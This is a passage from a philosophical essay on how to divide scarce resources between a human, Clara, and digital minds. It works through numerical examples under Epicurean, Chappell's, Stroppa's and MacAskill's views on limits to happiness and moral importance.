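Nussbaum also rejects the Stoic doctrine itself, because poverty and abuse affect people's hopes, thinking and moral strength, which the Stoics cared about most. She adds that those who do rise above misfortune have usually had good food and good parents early in life. If so, resources affect who becomes virtuous, and therefore who becomes happy even by the Stoic definition. The conflict then returns in a new form, since fifty units might raise and educate one human who will almost certainly never be a sage, while a single unit might run a mind that engineers had somehow made wise from the start.

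### If only suffering gives a claim

For an Epicurean, the limit of happiness is freedom from pain and fear. It seems natural to infer that beings in pain have a claim to help and that beings at the limit have none, because nothing could make them better off. Epicurus does not say this, and he describes justice as an agreement neither to harm nor to be harmed. But the inference fits his account of what is good.

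If happiness had a limit, a contented utility monster would have no claim to more resources, but one in agony would. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) thinks happiness may well have an upper limit. Chappell argues that it would be foolish to give up fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred or instant death, so a hundred good years are probably not worth twice as much as fifty. If the monster people imagine has a limit like this, feeding everyone to it would lower total happiness, and utilitarians would object as strongly as anyone else.

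Chappell does not think we can plausibly put a similar limit on the badness of suffering. In a thought experiment, a being lives for an immense time, cannot die and is in agony at every moment. Resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. Chappell thinks it would be right to give the being all unowned resources.

If one digital mind in the example started at −1,000 and gained 10 from each unit, all 100 units would raise it only to 0, which is still below the ceiling. Clara would gain 0.2 from each unit, so the total would be largest if she got nothing.

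A rule of always helping the worst-off first would give everything to the suffering mind even if each unit raised it by only 0.1, half of what Clara would gain. In a footnote, Chappell mentions Theron Pummer's name for this kind of problem, the "Priority Monster", a being so badly off that the slightest relief for it might justify great harm to everyone else. An Epicurean who ranked claims by the amount of pain would face the same problem.

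Suppose one being is at −220, nine others are at −200, and each of ten resources could relieve the first by 2 points or any of the others by 1. Some people would rather share the relief widely, giving one resource to each being, which leaves the first at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell would give all ten to the worst-off being, which brings everyone to −200, because treating beings with different needs identically is unfair to the one with the greatest need. This reasoning is persuasive when the resources belong to nobody, but much harder to accept when people must give up what they already have and die as a result. Chappell concedes this but still considers the verdict defensible in that case.

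Epicurus believed that severe pain never lasts long, which would rule out Chappell's example. But engineers could build a mind whose pain is both severe and long. The best advice Epicurus could give would be not to build one, and Shulman and Bostrom likewise want any compromise to include measures against the efficient production of misery.

Epicurus's view that death is nothing to us creates a further problem for Clara. Suppose killing her painlessly in her sleep would free her 50 units for fifty suffering minds. If Epicurus is right, she has no complaint, unless extra years at the limit are worth something. An Epicurean could object that people would live in fear if they knew such killings happened, but this would not protect Clara if nobody knew.

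### Limiting importance instead of happiness

Some modern philosophers allow happiness to be unlimited and place the limit elsewhere. In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa (2024) limits the moral importance of any one individual's well-being. The title refers to the conclusion that for any population, however large and happy, a population of one sufficiently happy individual would be better. Theories that add up well-being imply this, as do theories that average it.

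If happiness had a limit, a theory that adds up well-being would avoid the conclusion, since two people at 10 would have a larger total than any one person could have. Stroppa prefers not to rely on a limit, because philosophers still disagree about whether well-being has one. A theory that can handle unlimited well-being will also work if a limit exists.

In what Stroppa calls Asymptotic Prioritarianism, every increase in someone's well-being matters, but it matters less the better off they already are, and the importance of one life never passes a fixed bound. To apply this to Clara and a single mind, remove the ceiling and let a life at level *w* have an importance of

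20*w* / (*w* + 10).

Level 10 then counts for 10, level 90 for 18 and level 190 for 19, and no level counts for as much as 20. The division with the greatest total importance gives the mind about 18 units and Clara about 82. The mind is still far happier, at about level 177 to Clara's 16, and it would gain a great deal more from Clara's share. Epicurus would have had to deny that gain, but Stroppa accepts it and holds that too little of it matters to outweigh Clara's loss.

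With 100 minds, however, Clara again gets nothing. Each mind at level 10 counts for 10, so giving one unit to each yields 1,000, while serving Clara and fifty of them yields 510, as before. Stroppa limits how much one individual can count, but not how much many individuals can count together.

The theory also has implications that many people will dislike. A mind at level 190 can never gain more than 1 point of importance. Three units would raise Clara from 0 to 0.6, and this would matter more than any possible improvement in that mind's life. Stroppa accepts this as a drawback, but argues that anyone who rejects the Monstrous Conclusion has to accept something similar. Stroppa asks whether we really need to know how much better off Scrooge McDuck could be when we decide whether to feed a hungry child.

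A second problem is that the theory can rank many poor lives above one much better life. By the formula above, six minds at level 1 together count for 10.9, more than one mind at level 10, although their combined well-being is only 6. Stroppa therefore thinks it more promising to combine the theory with another, such as one on which a life counts in a population's favor only if it reaches a certain level. This would not help Clara if the hundred minds were all well above that level.

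### Limiting the value of similar lives

William MacAskill's proposal does address large numbers. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) begins with two worlds of the same size. Everyone in the first has a different and excellent life, while everyone in the second is a copy of the happiest person in the first. Most theories imply that the world of copies is better, because its total and average well-being are higher. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, and proposes that each additional near-duplicate of a life or an experience adds less value, so that their combined value approaches a bound.

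MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to a color wheel with tiny lights above it. Each good experience sends current to the lights near its color. The first few make that area noticeably brighter, but further ones gradually add less. A world with only red experiences leaves most of the wheel dark.

This matters only when there are a great many copies. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill explains that a second identical life adds almost as much value as the first. Suppose that lives of one kind, with a combined well-being of *W*, have a value of

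1,000,000 × *W* / (*W* + 1,000,000).

This is a scaled-up version of the formula in MacAskill's toy example. A hundred identical minds at the ceiling are then worth 999 instead of 1,000. Clara and fifty of the minds are together worth about 510, so she still gets nothing. But if both the resources and the number of minds keep growing, about 607,000 copies eventually reach the ceiling, and a unit given to another copy then adds no more value than a unit given to Clara. With only a ceiling on happiness this would never happen, because the next copy would always add another 10.

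The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some individuals worse off and none better off. MacAskill answers that most of us would choose a long life full of different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even though some moments of the varied life would be less good. He suggests that, morally speaking, we may all be living one life. But a person who chooses a varied life gets to enjoy the variety, while a copy that goes without its unit for Clara's sake does not get to enjoy Clara's life.

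Another reader worried that the view would favor creating one wealthy tycoon over helping many people with similar, moderately good lives. MacAskill admits this could happen, but only if the tycoon's life were different in kind, since higher well-being alone does not make a life different in kind.

Suffering is a harder problem for the view. If similar suffering also matters less as it accumulates, then in a world that already contains enough of it, one barely good life could justify adding a vast amount more. If suffering instead adds up without limit while good experiences do not, preventing even a tiny chance of enough suffering could take priority over everything else. MacAskill considers this problem the strongest argument against the view.

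Clara has another reason to be uneasy about it. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences instead of whole lives, and sorts them by what they are like, not by who has them. If one unit of resources could give a digital mind experiences just like Clara's, then 50 units could support fifty such minds, and spending them all on Clara would use far more than is needed to add her kind of experience to the range that exists.
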